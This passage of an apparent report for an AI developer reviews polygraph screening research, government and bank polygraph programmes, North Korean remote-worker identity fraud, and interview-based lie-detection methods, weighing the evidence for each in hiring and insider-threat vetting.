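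The decimals in these reviews look similar but measure different things, so the last column below gives rough equivalents. The equivalents for the Council's figures assume bell curves of equal width and a balanced threshold.

| Review | Evidence | Published figure | Share of correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Research Council, laboratory | 52 datasets | Accuracy index 0.86 | About 78% |
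| National Research Council, field | 7 datasets | Accuracy index 0.89 | About 81% |
| Gougler and colleagues, single issue | Part of 45 samples | Accuracy 0.89 | 89%, conclusive results only |
| Gougler and colleagues, several issues | Part of 45 samples | Accuracy 0.85 | 85%, conclusive results only |
| Honts and colleagues | 138 datasets | Correlation 0.69 | About 85% |

Even specialists confuse these measures. In their debate, both Grubin and Vrij said the Council had found 80 to 90 percent accuracy, although the Council had warned readers not to treat its index as a percentage of correct results.

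The Council also thought its range of 0.81 to 0.91, which covers the middle half of the datasets, probably overstated accuracy in real investigations. Medical tests seldom do as well in ordinary clinics as in their first trials, because doctors see messier cases and work less carefully than the developers did. Polygraph experiments similarly benefit from well-trained examiners, clear-cut guilt and testing soon after the event.

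### How confessions can inflate accuracy

In laboratory studies of the polygraph, the experimenter knows who committed the mock crime. Researchers who study police files usually rely on confessions to establish who was guilty, so they exclude cases without one. This biases the sample because examiners interrogate the people who fail, which makes a confession more likely after a failed test. Guilty people who pass are less likely to confess, so their cases tend to drop out of the study and the test looks more accurate than it is.

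In 1991, William Iacono, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, used a thought experiment to show how far this could distort a study. Charles Honts and Steven Thurber quote it in full in the American Polygraph Association's *Polygraph & Forensic Credibility Assessment* (2019). Iacono imagined 800 crimes, each with one guilty and one innocent suspect, and a polygraph no better than a coin toss. The police test one suspect, chosen at random. If that person fails, they don't test the other. A fifth of the guilty people who fail confess under interrogation, and nobody else confesses.

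In 400 of the cases, the police test the guilty suspect first. Half of those suspects fail, and 40 of the 200 confess. In the other 400, they test the innocent suspect first. Half of those suspects pass, so the police then test the 200 guilty suspects in the same cases. Of these, 100 fail and 20 confess, which also confirms that the 20 innocent suspects who passed before them were telling the truth.

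If police give 1,200 polygraph tests and 600 of the results are wrong, a researcher who studies only the cases confirmed by confession can still find no errors. The sample might contain 60 guilty people who failed and 20 innocent people who passed, all 80 of them classified correctly. It leaves out the 600 errors because none of them led to a confession. The police sent guilty people home when they passed, and an innocent person who failed had no way to prove the result wrong, because the guilty suspect had either passed already or never taken the test.

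Honts and Thurber object that hardly any real investigation follows these rules. Police often test the remaining suspects after one has failed. Some guilty people pass and confess later, when other evidence turns up. Honts and Thurber also call the 20 percent confession rate arbitrary, and cite a US military programme in which more than 90 percent of failed tests led to relevant admissions.

A higher confession rate does not weaken the effect. Raising it to 90 percent gives the researcher 360 confirmed results instead of 80, and all of them are still correct. The other two objections do weaken the effect. The table below applies them one after the other to the same coin-toss polygraph.

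| Rules | Confirmed results | Correct | Apparent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iacono's original rules | 80 | 80 | 100% |
| Police always test both suspects | 160 | 120 | 75% |
| Police test both, and 10% of guilty people who pass confess later | 240 | 140 | 58% |

When field studies use confessions to confirm who was guilty, their accuracy estimates can be distorted. The size of the distortion depends mainly on how much more likely a guilty person is to confess after failing the test than after passing it. If confession were equally likely either way, a test with a true accuracy of 50 percent would also show 50 percent accuracy in the confirmed cases. Field studies rarely report this difference in confession rates, so readers usually cannot correct for it.

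### What the two sides claim

The thought experiment is part of a broader case against the published accuracy figures. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2019), the critics Iacono and Ben-Shakhar reviewed the research since the Council's report and concluded that the quality of the research had changed little and that the Council's main findings still stood: the comparison question test does better than chance, but nobody knows its error rate.

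In their reply, Honts and Thurber mostly try to refute a stronger claim, that the test does no better than chance. They cite a 1996 study in which Honts found the test equally accurate in cases confirmed by confession and in cases confirmed by physical evidence or witnesses. This evidence is useful but not decisive because, as the National Research Council noted, a polygraph result can also influence an investigation, so police may look harder for physical evidence against someone who has failed.

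Two other field studies do not rely on confessions. They estimate accuracy mathematically from tests on pairs of people. Their correlations of 0.72 and 0.80 are at least as high as the field average of 0.71 reported by Honts and colleagues. Iacono and Ben-Shakhar dispute the method. If it is valid, it is the best solution to the confession problem so far, but the evidence for it comes from only two studies.

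Honts and Thurber also use wrongful convictions as evidence of the polygraph's accuracy. Among 215 exonerated people whose cases involved polygraph tests, 23 had failed a test before trial and 44 had passed one. A test no better than a coin toss should have produced about as many failures as passes. But these cases are a poor sample, because defence lawyers have reason to publicise a pass and keep quiet about a failure. Grubin himself described a famous case in which lawyers concealed a client's failed tests.

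Their last argument has weakened since they made it in 2019. They wrote that if confessions inflated field results, field studies should look far more accurate than laboratory ones, and that reviews had found no such gap. Their 2021 meta-analysis with Handler found a gap, with a correlation of 0.76 in field studies and 0.64 in laboratory studies.

Honts and colleagues attribute the gap to motivation, arguing that people with more to lose react more strongly to the question that threatens them. Selecting field cases by confession would produce the same gap. Experiments could separate the two explanations, since an experimenter can vary the reward without relying on confessions. In the meta-analysis, the correlation was 0.66 in experiments with an incentive and 0.61 in those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The evidence that high stakes improve accuracy therefore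 comes mostly from the field studies, where selection by confession may explain the higher accuracy.

Laboratory results show that polygraph tests perform better than chance, at least for mock crimes, and Iacono and Ben-Shakhar accept this. Researchers still disagree about whether the error rate in real cases is closer to one in ten or one in three, and the published studies can't settle the question.

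Researchers also disagree about what to compare the test with. Honts and colleagues argue that without it, police would fall back on unaided judgement, which is right about 54 percent of the time. In the CREST debate, Vrij responded to the same figure by saying that it comes from lay people judging a single statement, and that some interview techniques are right 75 percent of the time or more.

### Who has a stake in the answer

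The supporters have direct professional interests in polygraph testing. Honts, a licensed examiner, conducts tests and testifies about them professionally, as does Handler. Handler is also affiliated with Converus, a company that sells lie-detection technology, and edits the polygraph association's journal, which published Honts and Thurber's reply. Thurber declared no conflict of interest. Five of the six people who wrote the association's 2011 survey were officers of the association or editors of its journal by 2019, and Grubin was also an associate editor.

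The critics' interests are mainly intellectual. Ben-Shakhar is a leading researcher on the concealed information test, the comparison question test's main rival. Iacono often wrote with David Lykken, who developed that test. Vrij studies how to detect lies from what people say. Honts and colleagues add that some researchers testify in court against the comparison question test as well as for it.

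None of this shows that either side is wrong. But an employer would have more reason to trust figures from people with no stake in polygraph testing, and hardly any exist for screening tests.

### From a known theft to broad questions

The broad questions a screener has to ask, such as "Have you ever mishandled confidential information?", sound much like comparison questions. The National Research Council thought it plausible that this similarity makes lying harder to detect, since the test depends on a contrast between the two kinds of question.

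Honest people may also be unsure of the true answer. An engineer who once discussed a project with a friend has to decide whether that counts. In a laboratory study, participants know the true answer because the experimenter has told each of them whether to steal a watch. About half of them are usually guilty, and an examiner who expects half the people tested to be lying may behave differently from one who expects almost none to be.

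Grubin gave CREST a different explanation, that screening questions can be quite specific but the examiner collects too little data on each. Three questions asked three times each provide nine readings if they are all about one theft, but only three readings per issue if they are about separate issues. Each added issue also creates another chance of a false flag, as each extra yearly test does.

The two explanations suggest different remedies. If Grubin is right, an employer could recover most of the lost accuracy by asking about one issue at a time. His programme has developed a test of that kind. If the difficulty is that honest people don't know whether a broad question applies to them, more repetitions won't help.

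Sberbank's data offer some support for the second explanation. Asonov and colleagues trained software on 2,094 real screenings of applicants and staff to predict the examiners' verdicts. Its accuracy index was 0.83 for questions about criminal history, 0.73 for leaks of confidential information and 0.69 for breaches of the bank's internal rules. The bank has hundreds of rule documents, and the researchers suggest that some employees can't be sure they have never broken a rule.

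These figures measure agreement with examiners, not with the truth. Kotsoglou and Biedermann (2024) made this objection in *The unassailable nature of ground truth in scientific research*. They also rejected the bank's response, which was to have other examiners review doubtful cases and correct 30 of the verdicts. The corrected verdicts are still examiners' opinions. Asonov and colleagues work for the bank, while Kotsoglou and Biedermann declared no competing interests.

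There are few studies in which the researchers knew who was lying, and most are old. In a 1989 experiment described by the National Research Council, examiners using general screening questions missed 66 percent of the guilty participants. Examiners did far better in a US military study of the Test of Espionage and Sabotage, a screening format. They caught about 85 percent of the guilty participants and wrongly flagged about 22 percent of the innocent ones. But the true false-positive rate was higher, because examiners could look for another explanation of the reactions when they flagged an innocent participant, and the researchers then removed some of those people from the study.

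The Council found only one study of a real screening programme, which covered 769 tests of applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport between 1995 and 1997. The accuracy index was 0.81, but the study fell short of the Council's minimum standards. The questions were about convictions, bankruptcies and recent marijuana use, which are much easier to define than disloyalty.

In several screening experiments, examiners could sometimes tell that a person was lying but not which answer was the lie. An engineer who has copied files might react to a question about foreign contacts and satisfy the examiner by admitting to an undeclared lunch with an old classmate. The Council advised examiners to treat any flag as a possible sign of deception on any of the questions.

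Later work has added little. Nelson, Handler and Morgan (2012) reported 85.5 percent accuracy, with 8.6 percent of results inconclusive, for a screening test that Iraqi trainee examiners gave in a mock espionage exercise. This accuracy is close to the association's figure of 0.85 for tests with several issues, but the offence was again staged.

No validity study of a polygraph screening format seems to have been published in 2025 or 2026. Recent experiments have concentrated on the concealed information test. In *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, Celniak, Słapczyńska and colleagues (2026) had 20 of their 39 participants steal exam questions from a lecturer's laptop. After the researchers excluded five inconclusive recordings, the polygraph examiner had classified 88.2 percent of people correctly. With those five included, the figure was 77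 percent (30 of 39).

In the CREST debate (2025 or later), Grubin estimated that screening tests are about 80 percent accurate but agreed that the research to prove it is missing. Vrij said there was no basis for any figure without peer-reviewed studies. The rates assumed for the example company, 80 percent sensitivity and a 16 percent false-positive rate, are therefore close to what supporters believe a screening polygraph can do, and the true rates could be considerably worse.

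The National Research Council outlined an experiment that would help measure polygraph accuracy. An employer would randomly give some staff a real test and others a sham test, in which the chart secretly came from someone in the next room. Nobody would act on the results, and investigators would later establish by other means who had been deceptive. The example company could measure the false-positive rate quite precisely this way, but not sensitivity, because it has only 5 malicious insiders among its 5,000 staff and one extra miss would change the figure by 20 percentage points.

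## What happens when polygraphs are used to screen staff

Agencies that screen their staff by polygraph claim that it catches offenders, draws out admissions, and deters people from offending. Only the first claim requires the test to tell lies from truth. *The Limits of the Polygraph*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology by people who worked on the National Research Council's 2003 review, points out that the other two depend on what people believe about the polygraph. Supporters sometimes mistake a large number of admissions for proof that the test is accurate.

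### Testing at the US nuclear laboratories

The closest precedent for an AI developer is the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories. Its scientists, like AI researchers, had rare skills and access to valuable secrets. One large difference is that Congress ordered the department to give its staff polygraph tests, whereas US law bars most private employers from doing so.

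In 1998 US intelligence agencies found evidence suggesting that China had stolen nuclear weapons secrets from the laboratories. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born US citizen who worked at Los Alamos. (Prosecutors never charged Lee with passing secrets to China, and in 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling classified information.) The department had used polygraphs only to investigate particular events until March 1999, when it began using them to screen about 800 people in high-risk programmes, asking them about espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks, unauthorised foreign contacts and misuse of government computer systems.

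According to the Congressional Research Service, the department proposed in August to test 3,000 people, and that autumn Congress told it to test 13,000. In December Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said 800 would be enough, but Congress expanded the programme again the next year.

The department's stated reasons for testing were to deter leaks and learn of them early, to issue temporary clearances faster, and to give employees under unresolved suspicion a quick way to settle the matter. Passing may not settle it, however. If an employee is as likely to be guilty as innocent before the test, passing the test assumed for the example company (80 percent sensitivity, 16 percent false positives) still leaves about a 19 percent chance of guilt.

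Some employees at the weapons laboratories criticised the scientific basis of the tests throughout this expansion. In 2001 Congress told the department to revise the programme in light of the National Research Council's review, then under way. The review concluded in 2003 that polygraph screening gave the department "an unacceptable choice" between falsely accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many serious threats. It recommended that any agency still screening staff with polygraphs treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further.

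Members of Congress criticised the Department of Energy's first attempt at a revision. In October 2006 the department stopped testing applicants and employees unless there was a specific cause, but it refused to give up the polygraph altogether. It argued that doing so "cannot be reconciled" with its instructions from Congress, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Energy Dept Will Significantly Reduce Polygraph Testing*.

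The department can still test someone after a known incident, when a counterintelligence evaluation reveals something such as an undeclared foreign relationship, or when another agency requires a test for joint work or a posting. It also tests people it picks at random for a counterintelligence evaluation, so some screening continues. Under the 2006 policy, it may not deny anyone access to information based on a polygraph result alone.

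Nobody seems to have published a comparison of security breaches at the laboratories before, during and after general screening. The department changed its policy because of the scientific review and the political pressure around it, and no one knows whether the laboratories became more or less secure as a result.

### Catching offenders

A few spies have failed screening tests. Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Russia, showed signs of deception about foreign intelligence contacts in routine tests in late 1995, and the FBI arrested him a year later. Others have passed. Aldrich Ames, also of the CIA, began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985 and passed tests in 1986 and 1991 before his arrest in 1994. Ana Montes analysed Cuba for the US Defense Intelligence Agency while spying for the Cuban government. She passed a test in 1994 and kept working until her arrest in 2001.

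Such cases prove that a serious spy can pass a polygraph, but not how often this happens. A list of notorious spies probably makes the polygraph look worse than it is, because a spy who passes can go on spying for years, while one who fails early does less damage and may never become famous. Agencies may also have caught people they never named. But outsiders cannot credit a programme with secret successes, and agencies have at least as much reason to keep failures secret.

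A fair test of polygraph screening would follow everyone who took the polygraph, including those who passed, and use other evidence to establish who had offended. It would have to run for years, with investigators who didn't know the polygraph results, since they would otherwise look harder at the people who had failed.

The American Polygraph Association answers that mock crimes cannot reproduce the conditions of a real test. It cites 80 research projects since 1980 with accuracy between 80 and 98 percent. Most concerned specific events, but the association argues that screening tests record the same bodily reactions and may rely on the same psychology, so it sees no reason to expect much lower accuracy. In making this argument, the association overlooks how vague screening questions are. According to the Congressional Research Service, the association concedes that direct evidence on screening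 is scarce and blames a lack of research funding.

Many officials were far more confident than this evidence justifies. The essay in Issues in Science and Technology reports that many people in US intelligence, counterintelligence and law enforcement believed existing tests would find most spies in sensitive government posts. Programmes that fail very few people cannot do that. Misplaced confidence can do harm if managers relax other checks, such as periodic reinvestigation, for people who pass.

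### What Sberbank's records measure

Sberbank, the Russian bank whose results by topic appeared in the previous section, is one of the few employers that have published data from their own screening programmes. It tests people in sensitive roles before hiring, before promotion or every year. It carries out about a hundred screenings a day, each lasting at least two hours on average.

Asonov and colleagues wanted their software to give a second opinion on examiners' verdicts, so they looked for people whom an examiner had passed but the software strongly predicted would fail. Two experienced examiners reviewed 39 of these cases without knowing the original result or each other's opinion. Both rejected the original verdict in 13 cases, both upheld it in 9, and they disagreed in the other 17.

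The bank had assumed that its examiners made mistakes in at most 1 percent of screenings, and nobody could remember a routine review ever finding one. Asonov and colleagues put the error rate at 1.5 percent or more, which seems to count the 17 disputed verdicts as errors. The 13 agreed errors alone make up 0.6 percent of the 2,094 screenings. The disagreements may matter more to an employer, because they suggest that a borderline verdict depends heavily on who reads the chart.

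The labels in this dataset record what examiners concluded, not whether people lied, so software that predicted every label correctly would reproduce the examiners' judgements, including any mistakes the examiners share. The researchers' predictions improved when they added the person's job, the weather on the day of the test or the examiner's identity. They left weather and examiner identity out of the working version, partly because weather may reveal the city, and the share of failed tests differs between cities.

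The researchers looked only for people who passed but should have failed. Fewer than 7 percent of the screenings included a failed verdict, too few to search for people whom examiners had wrongly accused. An employer using the tool in this form would find more suspects but would not clear anyone.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is anything a person does on purpose to change a test's result. In a mock-crime experiment that Charles Honts, David Raskin and John Kircher published in 1994, about half of the guilty participants trained in countermeasures beat a comparison question test. If all 5 malicious insiders at the example company had such training and half of them beat the test, it would catch two or three of them instead of four, and would still flag about 799 innocent people.

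Evidence indicates that even experienced examiners cannot easily spot countermeasures, according to Issues in Science and Technology, although many officials believed they could. At Sberbank, the reviewers noted countermeasures in several screenings that the original examiner had passed.

Some people try countermeasures without any training. In a 2026 study comparing the polygraph with eye-tracking, Celniak and colleagues gave their 39 participants no advice on how to avoid detection, but the polygraph examiner still found signs of countermeasures in five examinations and excluded them. The polygraph's accuracy was 88 percent without those five people and 77 percent with them.

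Three of the five excluded people were guilty and two were innocent. An employer that treated countermeasures as a sign of guilt would have caught 18 of the 20 guilty participants but also accused 4 of the 19 innocent ones. That policy would be much worse in a workforce where almost everyone is innocent. If staff at the example company used countermeasures at the same rates, about 526 innocent people would use them, compared with an average of fewer than one of the 5 insiders. A study of 39 people is too small to establish these rates precisely, but nervous honest people clearly try to influence the result.

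The eye-tracking test needed no exclusions and classified 37 of the 39 people correctly. The researchers tried three types of classifier, and this was the best result. The other two classified 64 and 74 percent of people correctly on the same recordings after similar tuning, so the result needs repeating on new people. Both tests also measured whether people recognized details of a known theft, and a screener has no known theft to ask about.

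### Admissions

An admission can be useful even if the polygraph reading is worthless, because the employer can investigate it without relying on the reading. Suppose an engineer admits to advising a start-up because they believe the machine will expose a lie. The employer can look up the start-up's registration, speak to its founder and check whether the engineer has sent it any files.

Admissions cannot show that a polygraph reading was accurate. The 85 people in the Department of Energy's programme who showed significant responses and then admitted minor infractions may have been reacting to something else.

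Employers also need to know how many admissions they would have got from an ordinary interview. They could find out by randomly assigning staff to the same interview with no polygraph, a working polygraph or a sham one. Investigators would count only admissions that they could confirm and that were serious enough to change a decision. Any increase with the sham over the plain interview would come from people's belief in the machine, and any further increase with the working polygraph would come from its readings. Nobody seems to have run this comparison on employees. The sham would also require the employer to deceive its own staff.

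A simple count of admissions would overrepresent trivial ones, because conscientious people are likely to confess small breaches, while someone working for a foreign intelligence service has the most to lose by talking. An innocent person who is told that the chart indicates deception may also look for something to confess so that the session can end. An employer should therefore check an admission as carefully as a denial. It also has to decide in advance how it will handle minor breaches, because if it dismisses people who admit them, their colleagues will learn to say nothing.

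### Deterrence

The prospect of a polygraph could deter staff from misconduct they had not considered when they were hired, which screening at hiring cannot detect. For example, if a rival offers an engineer money for files two years after the engineer was hired, the engineer might refuse because a polygraph is due next month.

The Council's reviewers expected polygraph screening to have some deterrent effect, based on field reports and indirect scientific evidence. A study by the US National Science Foundation and a White House science office also concluded that polygraphs have "preventative value as a deterrent", according to the Congressional Research Service. But it also said that more data on actual security compromises would be exceptionally useful. Neither group estimated how many violations testing prevents.

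To test directly whether polygraphs reduce serious offences, researchers would randomly assign some groups of staff to regular polygraphs and others to none, then compare how many people offended with and without them. If one person in 1,000 would otherwise offend and polygraphs halved that rate, a trial would need about 47,000 people with polygraphs and 47,000 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, by a standard calculation that assumes investigators discover every offence. The example company, with 5,000 staff, is too small to run such a trial.

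A study of whether polygraphs deter misconduct could measure minor breaches, such as moving work files to personal storage, which computer logs record whether or not anyone confesses. But a polygraph that discourages these breaches may have little effect on someone whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited and prepared for the test.

The National Research Council thought that a lenient test could still deter people if they didn't know exactly where the threshold was, but that the effect would be much weaker if everyone knew that nobody failed. This gives an employer a reason to hide from its staff how the test performs. That would be difficult at an AI developer, where researchers who are used to judging statistical evidence can read the published error rates.

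If staff respond mainly to the chance of being tested, testing a random tenth of them each year might give an employer much of the benefit of testing everyone, with a tenth of the false flags. Nobody has measured whether a one in ten chance of a test deters anyone.

### The Pentagon's search for leakers

The US Department of Defense's recent use of polygraphs on its headquarters staff mixes detection with deterrence. In 2025 it tested senior officers and advisers to find the source of leaks, but stopped after one adviser complained to the White House. It issued no final report, according to Salon (2025), which relayed the Washington Post's reporting. That October the Post reported a plan for random polygraph tests among about 5,000 headquarters staff (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2025).

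In August 2026 investigators gave polygraph tests to roughly 50 members of the US Joint Staff, which supports the country's most senior military officers, to find out who had told journalists about matters including a munitions shortage in the Iran war. Loving (2026), in *Pentagon Puts Roughly 50 Joint Staff Members Through Polygraph Tests*, relays the New York Times' account that investigators asked both officers and civilians whether they had given the press unauthorised information. The Free Press Journal reported that the tests were also a warning to other potential leakers.

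These tests fell somewhere between screening and the investigation of a specific incident. The leaks were known events, so examiners could ask narrower questions than in a general screen, but 50 people is a large pool of suspects. If one of them was the leaker, a test as accurate as the one assumed for the example company would wrongly flag about 8 of the other 49, and a person who failed would have about a 9 percent chance of being the leaker.

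In early September, two sources told CBS News that nobody had failed, according to the Libertarian Institute's *Dozens of Joint Staff Members Given Polygraphs in Hunt for Leakers*. If that was true, the examiners were much more lenient than the example assumes, because with a false-positive rate of 16 percent, the chance that 49 innocent people would all pass is about 1 in 5,000. Leniency protects honest staff but also makes it easier for a leaker to pass, and press reports that everyone passed can only make the tests less of a deterrent. Brian O'Neill, who spent 27 years at the CIA, argued that month in *The Pentagon is using polygraphs to hunt leakers* (2026) that such tests can seem to offer more certainty than they do.

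In late October the Pentagon fired Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, a senior planner on the Joint Staff, over accusations that he had leaked classified information (Stewart, 2026, *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information*). The Pentagon also referred him for criminal prosecution after an internal investigation, according to *Pentagon fires top general for alleged leaks to the media* (U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, 2026). That article listed no Espionage Act charge against him.

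A Pentagon official then said that Sylvia had failed polygraph tests. Some attorneys thought this disclosure might have broken privacy laws, according to CBS News' *Pentagon disclosure about fired general's failed polygraph may have violated privacy laws* (2026). The official's statement seems to conflict with the report that nobody had failed. Sylvia may have taken the tests later, or the earlier sources may have been wrong.

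Whether investigators had other evidence against Sylvia before he failed the tests matters more than the failures themselves. Failing a test as good as the example company's would raise the probability that he was guilty to about 83 percent if other evidence already made him seem as likely guilty as not, but only to about 9 percent if he was one of 50 people under equal suspicion.

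## Vetting and interviews, before hiring and during employment

An employer can check much of what an applicant says without judging whether the applicant is lying. A university can confirm whether it awarded a degree, and a company register lists a firm's directors. It makes sense to collect this evidence before the interview, so the interviewer can compare the applicant's answers with it.

### The order of checks

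| Step | False statement it can expose | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prove identity | A borrowed, stolen or invented identity | Passport or other official document, compared with the applicant's face |
| Verify education and work history | A degree the applicant never earned, an invented job, a false reason for leaving | University registries, former employers |
| Check records and conflicts of interest | A denied conviction, second job or stake in a rival | Court records, company registers, patents, publications |
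| Interview | An account that contradicts the records | Results of the first three steps |
| Repeat when access grows | A declaration that was true at hiring and no longer is | Fresh records, and the earlier answers |

The employer should find a referee's contact details itself, because an applicant who invents a job can also supply a friend to confirm it.

*The Lies we Live* (Jupe, Vrij and colleagues, 2016) cites an estimate that 40 to 70 percent of applicants lie or embellish on their CVs. An embellishment is therefore weak evidence that an applicant might steal. Even if every future thief embellished and 55 percent of other applicants did, finding an embellishment would multiply the odds that an applicant was a future thief by only about 1.8. An inflated job title and an invented employer also deserve different responses.

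Conflicts of interest are easier to check if the employer first asks for a written declaration of outside jobs, investments, advisory roles and funding. The declaration gives honest people a chance to disclose a tie, and it commits everyone to specific statements that the employer can later check against records. Linwei Ding, for example, had already founded a company when he told Google's investigator that he had no other job. A search of public company registers may reveal a tie like that, but it won't reveal messages with a recruiter or an understanding with an intelligence officer.

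The example company could repeat the checks before an employee joins the 500 staff with access to model weights. Someone hired three years earlier may have acquired debts, investments or a side business since the first check. The new access also gives the company a natural reason to ask, so the questions are less likely to feel like an accusation.

### Remote hires under false identities

Identity checks matter most for remote jobs, because the employer may never meet the person it hires. North Korea's government directs thousands of IT workers who take remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. The government receives an estimated 85 to 90 percent of what they bring in, according to the FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Expanding Use of Facilitators, Broadening Recruitment* (2026). These workers already have a concealed tie to the government when they apply, so a check at hiring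 could detect it. Linwei Ding may not have had any concealed tie when he applied.

Estimates of the scheme's revenue vary widely. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, puts it at $800 million a year, while Skadden's *North Korean Remote IT Worker Fraud* (2026) cites a United Nations estimate of $250 million to $600 million. Criminal cases give firmer but much smaller numbers. Two Americans sentenced in 2026 helped such workers get jobs at more than 100 US companies, using the stolen identities of at least 80 people. Their operation brought in more than $5 million, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. In another group of cases, the Justice Department counted more than 136 US companies and $2.2 million. These totals average about $50,000 and $16,000 per company, so many of the jobs probably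 lasted months rather than years.

The workers get past identity checks by paying Americans, who may appear on camera, sit the job interview, submit fingerprints or take a drug test for them. The employer then posts a laptop to an American address, where a paid helper keeps it online while someone abroad controls it. The FBI reports that the workers now spread their laptops over more homes, with fewer in each, so that one raid does less damage. Some also pass the work to freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria.

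A database check can confirm that a name and a social security number belong together, but a stolen identity passes because it belongs to a real person. Comparing a passport with a face is better, though Skadden notes that the FBI has warned of face-swapping software in video interviews. If a paid stand-in attends the check, the passport and the face may both be genuine. The employer has to establish that the same person sat the interview, showed the passport and now does the work. For a job with access to model weights, it could require the new hire to collect the laptop in person and work on site for the first weeks, because a stand-in would find it hard to do the job there for long.

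Some recruiters ask candidates to insult North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. Human Resources Director's *North Korean scammers are getting hired, then holding companies to ransom* (2026) describes a version in which the candidate has to call him a pig. A North Korean worker under supervision might refuse, but a hired American or Nigerian stand-in could easily say it.

The FBI says that no single sign reliably identifies these workers and recommends combining several weak ones throughout employment. It also warns that aggressive controls are unusually likely to produce false positives, because the workers' habits overlap with those of ordinary remote staff. Filtering out names linked to earlier frauds can also exclude the people whose identities the workers stole.

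Most of these workers want wages, but an AI developer could still lose secrets to them. According to the FBI, they almost always take data out of the company, because most have to record their screens to account for their working day. These recordings could capture unreleased research even if the worker never looked for it. Some have also extorted their employers.

### How well people judge lies

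An interviewer who relies on personal judgement alone does little better than chance. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges in *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006). People without special aids or training correctly classified 47 percent of lies and 61 percent of truths, or 54 percent of statements overall.

That is a sensitivity of 47 percent and a false-positive rate of 39 percent, so a judgment that someone is lying multiplies the odds that they are by only 1.2. If interviewers asked all 5,000 staff at the example company whether they had stolen anything and judged the answers with this accuracy, they would on average suspect 2 or 3 of the 5 malicious insiders and about 1,950 innocent people.

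The 54 percent figure also depends on the share of lies in the experiments, which is usually about half. People tend to believe what they hear, so they score higher when more statements are true. Among staff who almost all tell the truth, the same judges would be right about 61 percent of the time without being any better at recognising lies.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies much. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) cites an earlier review in which professionals such as police officers were right 55.5 percent of the time and lay people 54.2 percent. The paper's meta-analysis of 30 controlled studies found that training produced a small to medium improvement, of 0.33 standard deviations. Trained people became better at recognising lies, with no clear change in how well they recognised truths. Courses on what people say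 worked better than courses on body language or courses that gave feedback on past judgements.

Judging statements only by how detailed they are may achieve some of the same gain. *Does Biasing Nonverbal Information Deteriorate* reports three studies, with 109, 88 and 144 participants, in which people who followed this simple rule did better than people who used their own judgement.

### Asking for checkable details

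Liars want to give details because detail sounds honest, but an investigator could check some of them, so liars may offer details that nobody can verify. An engineer who was secretly meeting a rival might claim to have been on a long walk alone rather than at a lunch paid for by card. The verifiability approach therefore counts the details that someone could check through a named witness, a camera, a receipt or a phone record. Interviewers often warn people beforehand that they will check, which should encourage truth-tellers to supply more such details.

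The method did very well in a 2014 experiment by Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher. Some students stole an exam paper while others went about their normal business on campus. Afterwards, all of them wrote statements claiming to have done nothing unusual. Among students who had received the warning, truth-tellers gave about 18 checkable details on average and liars gave 7, a difference of 1.14 standard deviations.

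*The verifiability approach to deception detection* (Verschuere, Schutte and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 72 participants, following a plan published in advance. Truth-tellers again gave more checkable details than liars, but the difference was only 0.49 standard deviations. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, the accuracy index falls from 0.79 to about 0.64. Counting all details, checkable or not, separated truth-tellers from liars better, with a difference of 0.80 standard deviations.

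Two meta-analyses are consistent with the smaller figure. *Discriminating deceptive from truthful statements using the verifiability approach* found a difference of 0.49 across 28 comparisons, and *The verifiability approach* (2021) found 0.42 among 1,532 people. The first also found a smaller difference when participants had an incentive to appear credible, as job applicants do.

The experiment closest to a hiring interview found no statistically significant difference in the number of checkable details between true and false accounts. Jupe and colleagues analysed interviews with 31 employed people, who had at least a week to prepare. Each described their real job, a false job they had chosen and a false job the researchers had assigned. On average they gave 75 checkable details about the real job, 76 about the chosen false job and 67 about the assigned one. The interviewers had not warned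 them that anyone would check these details, so the experiment did not test the method in its strongest form.

All these studies counted checkable details without checking whether they were true. But if an applicant names a manager, a project and an office at another company, an employer can call that company to confirm them. A liar who supplies many false details would score well on the count but fail this check, so the main benefit to an employer of asking for such details is being able to verify them.

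### Asking unexpected questions

Liars prepare for the questions they expect, and *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* (Walczyk, Igou and colleagues, 2013) explains why unexpected questions might help detect them. A person who lies without preparation has to hold back the truth, invent something plausible and keep it consistent with what the listener knows. A liar who has rehearsed only has to remember an answer. An unexpected question should force the liar to start inventing again, while a truthful person can recall what happened.

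In a 2009 experiment, Aldert Vrij and colleagues separately interviewed pairs of people about a lunch they said they had eaten together. Some pairs had been to the restaurant, and others had only agreed on a story. The interviewers asked predictable questions first, then unexpected ones about the layout of the restaurant and the timing of events, and asked each person to draw the restaurant. The liars' answers to the predictable questions matched well. The researchers could correctly classify up to 80 percent of people by comparing each pair's responses to the unexpected questions, especially the drawings.

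An employer rarely has two people who must tell the same story, and results for single interviewees are weaker. Nahari, Ashkenazi and colleagues (2019), in *'Language of lies'*, examined studies that counted details in answers to unexpected questions, as well as the "model statement" method, in which the interviewer first gives an example of a very detailed account to show how much to say. When the threshold was set so that no truthful person failed, the two methods missed about 60 percent of liars on average, and all of them in some studies. When it was set so that half of truthful people failed, unexpected questions caught 62 percent of liars and model statements caught 74 percent.

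Those thresholds also differed between studies. A threshold that worked in one sample would have classed every truth-teller in another as a liar, because how much people say depends on the topic and the setting. An AI developer would have to set its own threshold using staff whose honesty it already knew.

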